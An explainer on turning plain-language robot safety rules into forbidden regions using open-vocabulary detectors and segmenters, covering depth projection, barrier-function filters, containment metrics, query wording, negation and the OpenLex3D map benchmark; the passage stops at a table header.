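# Specifying robot safety constraints through open-vocabulary perception

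## How a written rule becomes a region the robot avoids

A safety constraint limits where a robot may go, or how it may move, while it carries out a task. Engineers usually write these limits in advance as geometry, such as the walls on a floor plan, a fence around a machine, or a minimum distance to the nearest surface. With vision models that accept free text, a person can instead state a rule in ordinary words, such as "avoid the rug". An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and any text query and returns boxes or outlines around whatever matches the text, so it can locate the rug in the robot's camera image. Software then works out where on the floor those pixels lie, and the controller keeps the robot off that area.

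Without a written rule to avoid it, most robots would drive over a rug. An indoor robot typically navigates with SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), software that builds a map from sensor readings and tracks the robot's position in it. A rug a centimetre thick has nearly the same shape as bare floor, so the map shows it as free space. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* that the rugs, workout mat and weights in their simulated homes all have this problem. The rug is off limits because its owner values it, which depth sensors can't measure.

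### From a word to a score

The detector needs a text query to search for, which can be the command itself or just the noun in it. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model fills in a short form with fields for the kind of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. The vision model then searches for the object named in the form.

Word and picture meet as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. One neural network, the text encoder, turns "rug" into such a list, and an image encoder turns a picture, or a piece of one, into a list of the same length. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows:

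cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a toy example with two-number embeddings, if "rug" is (0.8, 0.6), an image patch at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a patch at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. These scores are meaningful because of how the encoders are trained. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the objective as raising the similarity between images and their own captions while lowering it for mismatched pairs. The encoders are never given a definition of a rug, so which patches score high for "rug" depends on how people captioned their pictures, and the person giving the order may use the word differently.

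*Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector called OWL-ViT, built on such a pair of encoders. The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and outputs a list of numbers for each. The detector computes a box and an embedding from each list, so it proposes at least 576 boxes per picture, most of them around no particular object. It then compares each box's embedding with the query's embedding, whereas an older kind of detector would sort each box into one of a fixed set of categories. *Video OWL-ViT* (2023) defines the comparison as the inner product of the two embeddings (the same as the cosine when both have length 1), scaled and shifted by learned numbers. A squashing function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Each query is scored separately, so one object can score high for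 "rug", "carpet" and "floor".

For the rug, Santos and colleagues use the successor model, OWLv2. Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023), in *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, trained it largely on web images that the older detector had labelled automatically. Average precision, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, rose from 31.2% to 44.6% on rare categories, for which nobody had drawn training boxes. This is a big gain, but OWLv2 still makes many errors on uncommon things.

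Someone then has to choose a score threshold, and the system keeps only the boxes that score above it. A lower threshold produces fewer misses, where the detector fails to report an object the rule covers, but more false alarms, where it reports one that isn't there. There is no standard value. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, leaving SAM 3, a recent model that returns outlines, at its default of 0.5 and calibrating a separate threshold for each of the others. A score of 0.5 represents different amounts of evidence in different models, and it is not the probability that the speaker would call the object a rug.

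### From pixels to a patch of floor

Each detection that passes the threshold is either a box or a mask, the set of image pixels that a model assigns to one object or category. Seen from above and turned 45 degrees, a square rug fills only half of the upright box around it, so a robot that works from the box will treat the bare floor in the other half as rug. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes overstate the object's size in this way. A mask follows the rug's edge more closely, so the robot can use the floor at the corners of the box, but it has no safety margin if the mask's edge is slightly wrong.

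So far the rug exists only in the image. Linking a word in a rule to particular pixels, and from there to a place in the room, goes by the name of grounding, and the second half of it needs depth. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the equations for CORE, a system in which a vision-language model proposes the rules from the camera view and SAM 3 finds the objects. For a pixel in column p and row q at depth d, the position relative to the camera is

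X = d (p − c_x) / f_x,  Y = d (q − c_y) / f_y,  Z = d

where f_x and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. The camera on the gripper of their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, has focal lengths of 552 and its centre at (320, 240). Suppose a rug pixel lies in column 596, row 378, at a depth of 4 metres. Then X = 4 × 276 / 552 = 2 metres to the right, Y = 4 × 138 / 552 = 1 metre down, and Z = 4 metres ahead. If the depth reading is 10% too long, the point slides 0.4 metres farther away and 0.2 metres to the side. The robot's own position estimate then places the point in the room, and a heading error of five degrees would shift it by about another 0.4 metres. Ravichandran and colleagues throw away readings beyond 7 metres because depth estimates got worse past that range. They also discard everything within 3 metres, where obstacles tend to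 block the view that the vision-language model needs.

The points, flattened onto the floor plan, form the inferred forbidden region, which is the area the robot's perception marks as off limits. Systems combine evidence over time differently. Santos and colleagues take the union of all projected boxes and never remove any, so one false alarm blocks that patch of floor for the rest of the run. CORE divides the floor into cells 0.2 metres wide and counts how many safe and unsafe points fall in each. A cell is treated as safe if at least half of its points are safe. This filters out occasional false alarms, but also real detections if they come too rarely.

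### The safety filter

A safety filter is a controller layer that changes a planned action only when the action would lead into the inferred forbidden region, so the planner that moves the robot across the room need not contain anything about rugs. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) splits the filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, and a scheme for intervening.

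One common way to build the filter uses a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. For the rug, CORE's choice will do: h(x) is the distance to the edge of the forbidden region, with a minus sign if the robot is inside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available action u satisfies

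dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. They prove that if h is smooth enough and does not go flat at the boundary, a robot that starts in the safe set and always acts within this condition never leaves it. (If noise pushes the robot across the line anyway, h is negative, the right-hand side turns positive, and the condition forces the robot back out.)

In practice the condition works as a speed limit on approach. CORE uses α(h) = 0.25h, with distance in metres and time in seconds. Four metres from the rug the robot may close in at up to 1 metre per second, at 2 metres the limit is 0.5, and at the edge it is zero. Motion along the edge doesn't change h and stays free. Among all the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's choice u_nom:

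minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the rug and the planner commands 0.5 metres per second towards it and 0.2 along its edge. The limit on approach speed is 0.25, so the filter reduces the speed towards the rug to 0.25 and leaves the speed along the edge unchanged. Standing still is always permitted outside the region, so the robot can always avoid the rug, but it can also get stuck in a doorway if the forbidden region is inflated.

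Filters based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Santos and colleagues use, compute for every state the greatest distance from the forbidden region that the robot could maintain in the worst case. They take over from the planner when that distance falls to the safety limit. Sampling-based filters, like that of Feng and colleagues, simulate a few dozen candidate action sequences at each step and score each by its smallest margin from the forbidden region. If the planner's action leaves too small a margin, the filter falls back on the safest sequence it found.

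All of them make an assumption about timing. Ravichandran and colleagues explicitly assume that an update to h never suddenly places the robot's current position inside the forbidden region, so perception has to find the rug before the robot reaches it. Their grounding step takes 0.75 seconds on average, with a wide spread, and the model that proposes rules takes 4.37 seconds. At half a metre per second, the robot travels about 0.4 metres during grounding and 2.2 metres while the model proposes rules.

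Some robots have no such chain. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Feng and colleagues describe two well-known examples, RT-2 and OpenVLA, as trained end to end, with a focus on carrying out tasks rather than on explicit safety guarantees. Adding "avoid the rug" to the instruction may well change the movements. But the policy need not produce a box, a mask or a marked patch of floor, so there may be nothing to lay over a floor plan and check before the robot moves. A safety filter can be added to a VLA policy, as it can to any planner, but something must still supply the filter with a forbidden region.

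### Which region the guarantee covers

Santos and colleagues distinguish two sets that ordinary control theory treats as one. The first is the failure set "in the human's mind", here called the true forbidden region: the places the speaker meant the robot to avoid. The second is the inferred region that the software built. The barrier theorem, the reachability computation and the sampling scheme all concern the second. If the filter works perfectly, the robot stays out of the inferred region. It follows that the robot is sure to keep the rule only if

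true forbidden region ⊆ inferred forbidden region

that is, if every bit of rug lies inside the patch that the robot has marked. Any strip of rug left outside the patch is floor as far as the filter is concerned, and the robot may drive there with the mathematics fully intact. Any bare floor inside the patch is space the robot gives up for nothing, and enough of it can cut off the goal.

The failure counts for CORE fit this. It succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs on the real robot. Ravichandran and colleagues trace failures in 9.0% of runs to grounding, 3.9% to a badly chosen rule, and none to the control layer. Thirty runs is a small sample, but there were also no enforcement failures in 60 simulated runs.

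Common accuracy measures do not test containment. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two regions overlap divided by their combined area, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Area ratio is the size of the inferred region divided by the size of the true one. As an example, a hallway can be represented as a single row of floor squares, with a rug on squares 1 to 10 and three detectors that each mark a different stretch.

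| Squares marked | IoU | Area ratio | Rug squares left open | Bare squares blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 to 15 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

The region with the best IoU lets a wheel onto the rug. The only region that protects the whole rug has a mediocre IoU and looks too large by area ratio. A detector that leaves half the rug open gets a perfect area ratio of 1.0, because area ratio compares sizes and ignores where the regions are. Both metrics are still informative, and Santos and colleagues report both for their rug and gym trials, but neither can guarantee that the robot will keep the rule.

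The same problem arises in detecting pedestrians for automated driving. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show a predicted box with IoU above 0.5 that leaves part of a person uncovered and another with IoU below 0.5 that covers the person entirely. They therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the true one. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) replaces IoU with intersection over ground truth, the share of the true object that the prediction covers. The three rows above score 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5 on this metric, which ranks them correctly for safety. But a detector that marks the entire hallway would also score 1.0, so one needs a second metric for how much floor the prediction blocks.

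The obvious fix is to enlarge every box. Cheng and colleagues measure the largest enlargement that any training image needed, 1.9 times in width and 1.2 times in height in their illustration, and apply it to every later detection. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) derives the enlargement needed in the worst case from a guaranteed minimum IoU. Enlargement can block a lot of free floor. If a detector marks only squares 1 to 5 of a ten-square rug, an IoU of 0.5, the region must be stretched about its middle to three times its length to reach square 10, which also blocks five squares of bare floor on the other side. Enlargement also can't help if the detector misses the rug entirely. When Cheng and colleagues checked their argument with a theorem prover, it failed until they added the premise that the human-drawn labels contain the pedestrian. Similarly, for a rule in words, the test labels must match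 what the speaker meant by "rug".

### Looking again

A moving robot sees the rug many times, so the effect of a missed detection depends on how the system combines frames. Suppose the detector has a recall of 0.9 per frame, meaning that it reports nine in ten of the objects it should, and that errors in different frames are independent. The chance that three frames in a row all miss the rug is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This is the chance that the rug goes unmarked if one detection is enough, as it is when the system takes the union. If a cell needs a majority of three equally weighted frames, as it roughly would under CORE's counting rule, the chance rises to 0.028.

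The benefit of repeated looks depends on misses being independent between frames, and often they are not. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts two causes of error in driving: rain, which disturbs each measurement separately, and a reflective car body, which disturbs all of them because it stays reflective. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models the second kind by giving each object a hidden yes-or-no property, "detectable". If 5% of rugs are undetectable for this model and it finds the rest 94.7% of the time, the overall recall is still about 0.9, but the chance of missing a rug in every frame is at least 0.05 however many frames the robot takes. If 10% are undetectable and the rest are always found, three frames reveal no more rugs than one. A recall of 0.9 on a test set is compatible with all of these cases.

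Ravichandran and colleagues' safety bound contains the factor (1 − m)^k, where m is the chance of detecting an unsafe region in one measurement and k is the number of measurements. Because a region that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later, they set m deliberately low and reserve part of the permitted risk for situations in which the vision model fails. With a total risk of 10%, a third of it reserved, they guarantee that 90% of trajectories stay safe, provided that m is calibrated correctly and such situations are as rare as the reserve allows.

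Some persistent misses have a temporary physical cause, such as glare on a glossy floor covering, which goes away when the robot turns. Turning doesn't fix a category mismatch, where the model applies a word to a different set of things than the speaker meant. Suppose the owner's "rug" is a sheepskin, and the model groups sheepskins with animal hides, well away from rugs. It will give the sheepskin a low score in every frame, so collecting more frames won't help. The average recall of 0.9 is no guide to this object, whose own recall is close to zero. A different query might help, as might a question to the owner or a map that keeps several possible labels for each object, with a calibrated probability that the right one is among them.

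A model can match a name to the wrong object and still outline that object accurately, which makes the mistake hard to spot. Liang and colleagues edited 2,146 photographs so that an object stayed in place while its surface, surroundings or material changed, then queried models with a plausible but wrong name. SAM 3 returned a confident mask for 21.2% of the wrong names, nearly always on the edited object itself. It did worst when the material had changed, as with a dove turned into a crystal sculpture. In 37.8% of those images, it outlined the object under the wrong name but not under the correct one. OWLv2 paired with a mask model did the same in 48.0%. These images were designed to mislead, so the rates will be lower in an ordinary living room. Having GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's masks reduced acceptance of wrong names to 13.5% overall and 29.2% where the material had changed.

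## "Obstacle on the street": how the wording of a query changes what a detector misses

A detector can produce a confident mask for a wrong name and miss an object that was named sensibly. Someone writing a rule for a delivery robot might use "object", "obstacle" or "something" for a box lying in the road, without expecting the choice to matter. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave four open-vocabulary detectors five vague queries of this sort and counted the objects that each one missed.

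Their real photographs come from LostAndFound, a set of street scenes with toys and other small objects on the road. They kept the 179 images with exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels, roughly a 55-pixel square. A box counted as a hit if its score passed 0.1 and its IoU with the labelled box was above 0.5. An object without a hit was a miss, and a box that matched no labelled object was a false alarm. The table gives the counts for Grounding DINO, which the robot-arm safety layer AEGIS also uses to find the obstacle, and for YOLO-World, a model built for speed.

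| Query | Grounding DINO: misses | Grounding DINO: false alarms | YOLO-World: misses | YOLO-World: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 1,888 | 157 | 0 |
| "object . animal . person" | 12 | 2,540 | 95 | 561 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 2,033 | 46 | 197 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 1,562 | 170 | 1 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 2,400 | 139 | 71 |

Grounding DINO missed 7% of the objects with its best query and 44% with its worst. For YOLO-World, the range was 26% to 95%. Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a fixed list of categories, missed 142 of the 179, so an open vocabulary helps if the query is good. But a good query for one model can be a poor one for another. OmDet-Turbo, a third open-vocabulary detector, missed 25 objects with "obstacle on the street" and 53 with "object on the street", while both models in the table missed more with "obstacle on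 the street".

Changing the wording sometimes trades misses against false alarms, much as moving the score threshold does. "Object . animal . person", where the full stops separate three categories, gave Grounding DINO its fewest misses and its most false alarms, about 14 per image. YOLO-World with "obstacle on the street" raised one false alarm in the entire set but found only nine objects. Other queries are worse on both counts, such as "something on the street", which gave Grounding DINO more misses and more false alarms than "object".

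A developer who chose a query by the area under its precision-recall curve, which falls with both missed objects and false detections, could easily choose the wrong one. Grounding DINO scored 0.65 with "object" and only 0.17 with "object . animal . person", although the second query missed 12 things and the first missed 25. For a robot that must not hit anything, the second query is better, provided that the robot can still find a way through the 14 false boxes.

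The false alarms are probably overcounted. LostAndFound doesn't label every object in its images, so a box around a parked car would count as a false alarm even though it is a reasonable answer to the query "object". Missing labels are common. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked samples of several datasets and found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects in KITTI, a driving dataset, and 13.1% in COCO, a general one. The table also counts a loose box around the right object as both a miss and a false alarm.

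### How the words reach the picture

OWL-ViT compares the query with the picture only at the end, using finished embeddings, so the wording changes the scores of the boxes but not the boxes themselves. Grounding DINO combines the two much earlier. As Mütze and colleagues describe it, one network extracts features from the image and a language model, BERT, extracts features from the text. A "feature enhancer" then adjusts each set of features using the other. The model selects the image features most relevant to the text as starting points for boxes, which a decoder refines using both text and image again. A different word can therefore change which parts of the picture the model selects as starting points.

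YOLO-World uses CLIP, OpenAI's pair of text and image encoders, to turn the nouns in the query into embeddings. It fuses these with image features at several levels of detail. Its final layer outputs boxes and object embeddings, which are compared with the text embeddings.

Extra words in a query can also produce extra boxes. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts*, observed that current detectors make predictions for single words or pieces of words rather than for a whole caption. They described a packet of dried fruit in a sentence that mentioned a line of small text, and a detector drew small boxes around the print on the packaging. "Street" might similarly lead a detector to draw boxes around the road surface, though Mütze and colleagues don't break down their false alarms by word. They also don't explain why "obstacle"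 did so badly with two of the models. One plausible reason is that people who caption photographs write "tyre" or "cardboard box" and seldom "obstacle", so the encoders had few examples to learn from.

"Obstacle" and "something" are not really synonyms of "object". Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, controlled for this by comparing only wordings that should pick out the same things, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". They ran four detectors on 30 categories from COCO and 30 from LVIS, a dataset with many rarer categories, and measured average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for every wording. The gap between a category's best and worst wording averaged 23.4 points on COCO and 29.9 on LVIS for Grounding DINO, 5.3 and 5.1 for OWLv2, and 6.6 and 13.0 for a newer version of YOLO-World. Grounding DINO's gap for "person", measured on 481 images, was 38.4 points,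 which is worrying because most safety rules are about people.

Some of these gaps occur because the detector finds the object but scores it below the threshold. In one photograph, OWL-ViT put the same box around a person at a food truck for two queries, scoring it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, a robot told to avoid humans would have ignored that person.

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the language rather than the detectors. Two raters independently judged whether each phrase was equivalent to its category. They agreed 70.6% of the time, which is no better than chance given how often each said yes. When Thakur and Singhal kept only the phrases that both raters accepted as equivalent and natural, OWL-ViT's gap on COCO shrank from 19.8 points to 7.7, while Grounding DINO's fell only from 23.4 to 22.4.

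A robot could run several wordings and merge the boxes, though each wording needs its own detector pass. A merging rule that favours boxes that the wordings agree on raised Grounding DINO's average precision on LVIS by 5.0 points compared with its average for a single wording, but lowered OWLv2's by 2.4 points. For a safety rule, it may be better to keep every box that any wording finds and accept the extra false alarms, since this can only reduce misses.

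### Where in the image the object lies

To vary the objects while keeping the scenes fixed, Mütze and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint new objects into the photographs. They drew an oval over the original object and asked for a "hybrid" of up to four random dictionary words, 20 times per scene. After discarding failures, they had 3,539 images. Grounding DINO missed 38% of the objects with the query "obstacle on the street" and 54% with "something on the street", which were again its two worst queries.

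Misses were concentrated in particular scenes. Across four versions of the synthetic set, each with different objects in the same places, the number of misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. The correlation with the real photographs was weaker, at 0.44 to 0.61. The scene or the object's position therefore mattered more than which object was there. To find out which, the researchers made 2,000 copies of each of several selected scenes, with a random object at a random place on the road. Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters, and scenes that had been hard at the original position were often easy at others. The clusters remained when every object was a "robot" painted into a scene from NuImages, another driving dataset. Their locations varied with the scene, the model and the query, so an engineer cannot rely on a fixed map of where in the image the detector will miss objects.

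This is good evidence that location matters for vague queries, but much weaker evidence that the kind of object doesn't matter in general. Four of the five queries named no particular kind, and the fifth listed "animal" and "person" only alongside the catch-all "object". A rule about dogs works only if the detector can distinguish dogs from other things, and a test with "object on the street" can't measure that.

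Control tests with the query "object on the street" examined what Grounding DINO responds to in edited images. It found plain white ovals in 175 of 179 scenes and plain grey ones in 162. It found a pasted patch of road texture in only 1 of 16 images, and nothing in 21 images where the generator had erased the object and filled in background, so the seams of the editing are unlikely to explain the detections. Contrast with the road seems to explain many of them, since the detector found grey ovals exactly as often as the real objects.

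The synthetic images have other limits. In the location test, every object had a box of 100 by 130 pixels, whether near the camera or far down the road. A dog that size at the far end would be unrealistically large, and some blind spots may reflect these errors of scale. The images also cannot show how tightly a detector would outline a real object, because the reference box belonged to the thing that the generator had painted over. They are also single frames. As a vehicle approaches, an object moves across the image and may leave a blind spot in time or stay in one, and only video of real objects could show how often each happens. Mütze and colleagues plan to put real objects in the places where the detectors failed.

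### Asking for something that isn't there

A rule such as "keep away from dogs" always applies, but on most days there is no dog, and the detector has to return nothing. This is hard for Grounding DINO because its selection step picks the image features that fit the text best, and some features always fit best, even in an empty room. Only the score threshold can then reject them. Training may not help much. *WHAT "NOT" TO DETECT* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points out that models for locating a described object, including Grounding DINO, assume that the object exists.

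*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) measures how well several models can tell whether a named thing is in an image. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth.

| | Main test set | Driving images | Robot-arm images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (smallest version) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| OWLv2 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
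| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| People | 0.94 | not measured | not measured |

SAM 3's lead is partly a home advantage, since the test images and phrases come from the same pipeline as its training data. Still, the difference is very large, and two design choices help to explain it. The first is a separate output, the presence score, which estimates whether the named thing is anywhere in the image. The model multiplies it into the score of every mask:

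mask score = P(thing is in the image) × P(mask matches, given that it is)

If a room has no dog and the best mask scores 0.9 as a match for "dog", a presence score of 0.1 brings the product down to 0.09, far below the default threshold of 0.5. The second choice is the training data. In SAM 3's main set of high-quality annotations, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negatives, where the right answer is no mask, and many of the phrases had fooled an earlier version. In smaller training runs, adding 30 of these hard negatives per image raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68. In a separate comparison, adding the presence score raised it from 0.77 to 0.82.

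The presence score creates a safety risk because it scales the score of every mask in the image. If it is 0.4, even a perfectly placed mask falls below the 0.5 cutoff, and the robot treats the area as open floor. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found this problem with camouflaged objects, which one part of the network locates but the presence score suppresses. A rule about grey cables on a grey carpet could fail this way.

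In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested how SAM 3 handles queries for objects that are absent from a robot's own images. They searched stored views of eight apartments for 100 objects per apartment, 30% of them absent. When SAM 3 checked every stored image, the search reported 32% of the absent objects as found. When it checked only the five images whose captions best matched the query, that figure fell to 7.5%, but the search also located fewer of the present objects (63.8%, down from 72.5%).

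Arithmetic explains much of the first figure. If a detector gives a false alarm on one image in a thousand, independently, a search through 400 images has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms accumulate in the same way in a forbidden region defined as the union of all detections.

Wording also affects false alarms. Thakur and Singhal queried OWL-ViT on 100 COCO images for categories not labeled in each image, and 3.6% of the queries returned a box anyway. For 176 of 2,799 image-category pairs, whether OWL-ViT returned a box depended on the wording. A few of these boxes may have been correct, because COCO's labels are incomplete.

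A second model can check the first. Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with the output of a language model they had trained for the purpose, and the coefficient rose from 0.82 to 0.86. An off-the-shelf model is a riskier choice. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) collected about 950,000 web images on which at least one of three vision-language models reported an object that wasn't there. Moving the camera until the score rises is not a sure remedy either, because *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) found that a detector's confidence is a poor measure of how much of the named object is visible. Grounding DINO was the worst case.

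### "Without" and "except"

Some rules depend on something being absent ("stay away from people without helmets") or make an exception ("avoid everything except the cup"). If the software passes the whole phrase to a detector, the detector may respond to the nouns and ignore the word that reverses the meaning. Kang and colleagues show a detector drawing identical boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". The same error in the cup example would make the robot avoid only the cup, which is the one thing it is allowed to touch.

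They trace this to two causes. Negation words make up about 0.08% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images, so models get little training on them. The software that splits text into tokens also separates "not" from the word it modifies, and the model then gives "not" very little weight.

One of their two benchmarks is the negation subset of OVDEval, which contains contradictory pairs such as "black dog" and "dog that is not black". Grounding DINO had an average precision of 54.0 on it, but a model that draws the same box for both phrases still gets credit for the true one. On a stricter version of the score, which removes overlapping boxes on contradictory pairs, Grounding DINO got 36.8. Its false positive rate, which is how often it fails to reject a description that doesn't apply, was 63.2%.

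Kang and colleagues then generated about 91,000 captions with negation, merged "not" and its neighbour into a single token with extra weight on the "not", and retrained less than 0.1% of the model. The strict score rose to 47.6 and the false positive rate fell to 44.1%. On the other benchmark, D³, average precision on the 106 descriptions of absence rose from 22.5 to 29.7. Even with these gains, a filter that wrongly accepts 44% of the descriptions it should reject is far from usable. The evidence is also thin, as *Mastering Negation* (2026) still calls D³ the only resource designed specifically for testing such models on negative prompts.

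The safer course is to keep negation away from the detector. Software can query "person" and "helmet" separately and do the subtraction itself:

people to avoid = all people − people wearing helmets

This changes which errors are dangerous. A false detection of "person" leaves the robot less floor to use, but a false detection of "helmet" removes a bareheaded person from the forbidden region. A missed helmet only makes the robot keep its distance from someone it could have approached. The detector should therefore use a low threshold for "person" and a high one for "helmet". The same reasoning applies to the cup. A depth sensor can detect "everything" that stands up from the table without a text query, so only the cup needs to be named, and the dangerous error is mistaking a wine glass for the cup.

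Industrial systems for monitoring protective equipment avoid the problem by treating workers with and without helmets as two separate detection categories, as *Absence is Presence* (2026) describes. This works for a building site with one fixed rule, but nobody can train a category for every exception a person might think of.

SAM 3 doesn't close this gap and wasn't designed to. It accepts short noun phrases with one or two attributes, and Carion and colleagues leave longer requests to a language model that breaks them up and calls SAM 3 for each piece. In the apartment searches of Paul and colleagues, SAM 3 running on every image found 92% of the objects with short generic names, but its recall dropped sharply for phrases like "backpack by the couch". On a test of conversational requests, *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) measured an average overlap of 35% to 40% between SAM 3's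 masks and the correct ones.

SAM 3 also accepts negative examples, which are boxes the user draws around things to leave out. A user might try to express "except" this way, without words, but it worked poorly in *Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Meets SAM3* (2026), which pasted an example picture and a new picture onto one canvas. Accuracy fell as the number of negative boxes grew, and the model often labelled nearly the whole image as background. A safety filter given such a mask would treat almost all of the floor as free.

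## OpenLex3D: how often a map of a room has the right name for things

A detector finds only objects in the camera's view. When a robot backs away from a shelf, the vase it passed a minute ago is behind it, and the rule "stay away from the vase" still applies. The robot could keep a list of past detections, as the rug system of Santos and colleagues does, but that list contains only things the robot was already searching for. If the owner first mentions the vase when the robot is in another room, the robot has to drive back and look.

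An open-vocabulary semantic map is a 3D map whose points or objects carry embeddings instead of fixed names. Software can compare these embeddings with any text query later, so the robot doesn't need a second trip. *ConceptGraphs* (2023), which introduced one of the best-known systems of this kind, states that the map must handle concepts nobody specified in advance and stay efficient to maintain as the space and the running time grow. The drawback is that errors also persist. A detector that mistakes a vase for a lamp in one frame may get it right in the next, but a map can store "lamp" and return it for every later query.

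*OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often maps store the right name. It sorts naming errors into types that would affect a safety rule in different ways, though it involves no moving robot and no safety rules.

### Building the map

ConceptGraphs takes a series of colour images, each with depth readings and the camera's position. It first runs a segmentation model that outlines things in each image without naming them. It crops the image around each outline and feeds the crop to CLIP, whose image encoder returns an embedding. ConceptGraphs also uses the depth readings to convert the outlined pixels into a small cloud of 3D points, with the same geometry used to place the rug on the floor.

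The software must then decide whether the new cloud is part of an object already in the map. Hellesylt, Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues (2026), in *TRACKGRAPH*, explain that ConceptGraphs merges observations by how far they overlap in space and how similar their embeddings are. HOV-SG, a system that also groups objects by room and floor, does the same. Each object then needs one embedding that represents all its views, and a common choice is a running average. If f is the average over n views and g is the embedding from a new view, the update is

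f_new = (n f + g) / (n + 1)

HOV-SG instead clusters the embeddings of the points within each object and keeps one representative embedding. To answer the query "vase", the software embeds the word and computes its cosine similarity with each object's stored embedding.

OpenMask3D reverses the order. It first uses a network trained on a fixed set of categories to divide a finished 3D model of the room into objects, then computes embeddings for those objects from the images.

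Dense maps such as ConceptFusion and OpenScene compute an embedding for each pixel and project it onto the 3D points. They don't group the points into objects, so a query returns a score for every point but no outline. This preserves fine detail, but storage grows with the size and resolution of the map. *OV-MAP* (2025) describes how features spill over between adjacent small cells of the map, making neighbouring things hard to tell apart.

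### Scoring a name

Most earlier tests gave each object one correct label. On such a test, labeling a sofa "couch" is penalized as much as labeling it "fridge", though only "fridge" would make a rule about sofas fail. These tests can also overstate a map's accuracy because the list of possible labels is short. If "jug" isn't on the list, a map can label a vase correctly without being able to tell vases from jugs. Kassab and colleagues scored five methods on one dataset with its original 101 labels and again with 759, and the scores fell markedly when these plausible but imprecise labels were added.

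OpenLex3D covers 23 indoor scenes from three datasets. Eight are from Replica, which has clean digital copies of rooms, and eight are from ScanNet++, where the depth readings come from an iPhone and are noisy. The other seven are from HM3D, which consists of scanned homes of up to three storeys. Four annotators wrote as many labels as they could for each object, about 11 on average. They sorted the labels into correct names, names of things pictured on the object, and names of lookalikes.

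To score a map, the benchmark ranks 1,000 to 3,000 labels at each point in the scene by their similarity to the embedding the map stores there. The five most similar labels determine the point's outcome. The last column below gives the lowest and highest share of points with each outcome across seven methods and three datasets.

| Outcome | What the five best labels include | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
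| Synonym | a correct name for the object | 0.11–0.47 |
| Depiction | something pictured on the object | 0.00–0.03 |
| Visually similar | a lookalike | 0.01–0.11 |
| Clutter | the name of a neighbouring object | 0.08–0.30 |
| Missing | nothing, as the map has no object or feature there | 0.00–0.38 |
| Incorrect | none of the above | 0.10–0.59 |

A correct name anywhere in the top five counts as a synonym, even if a worse label ranks above it. For one smart board, OpenMask3D's first choice was "smart board screen", which the annotators had written for a different screen nearby. On its own this would be clutter, but "smart board" was also in the top five. (The website of OpenLex3D calls this measure "Top-5 IoU". It is really a frequency, and the six shares for each method add up to 1 apart from rounding.)

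The labels don't describe material, colour or what one can do with an object, so the benchmark can't test a rule about glass or fragile objects. They also omit many parts of larger objects, such as cupboard handles and sofa cushions. The scoring leaves out floors, walls and ceilings.

### How the maps did

The table shows three of the seven methods. The ConceptGraphs (GPT) variant sends the four best views of each object to GPT-4o, prompts it for a description in one or a few words, and stores that description's text embedding instead of the image embedding.

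| Map | Dataset | Synonym | Clutter | Missing | Incorrect |
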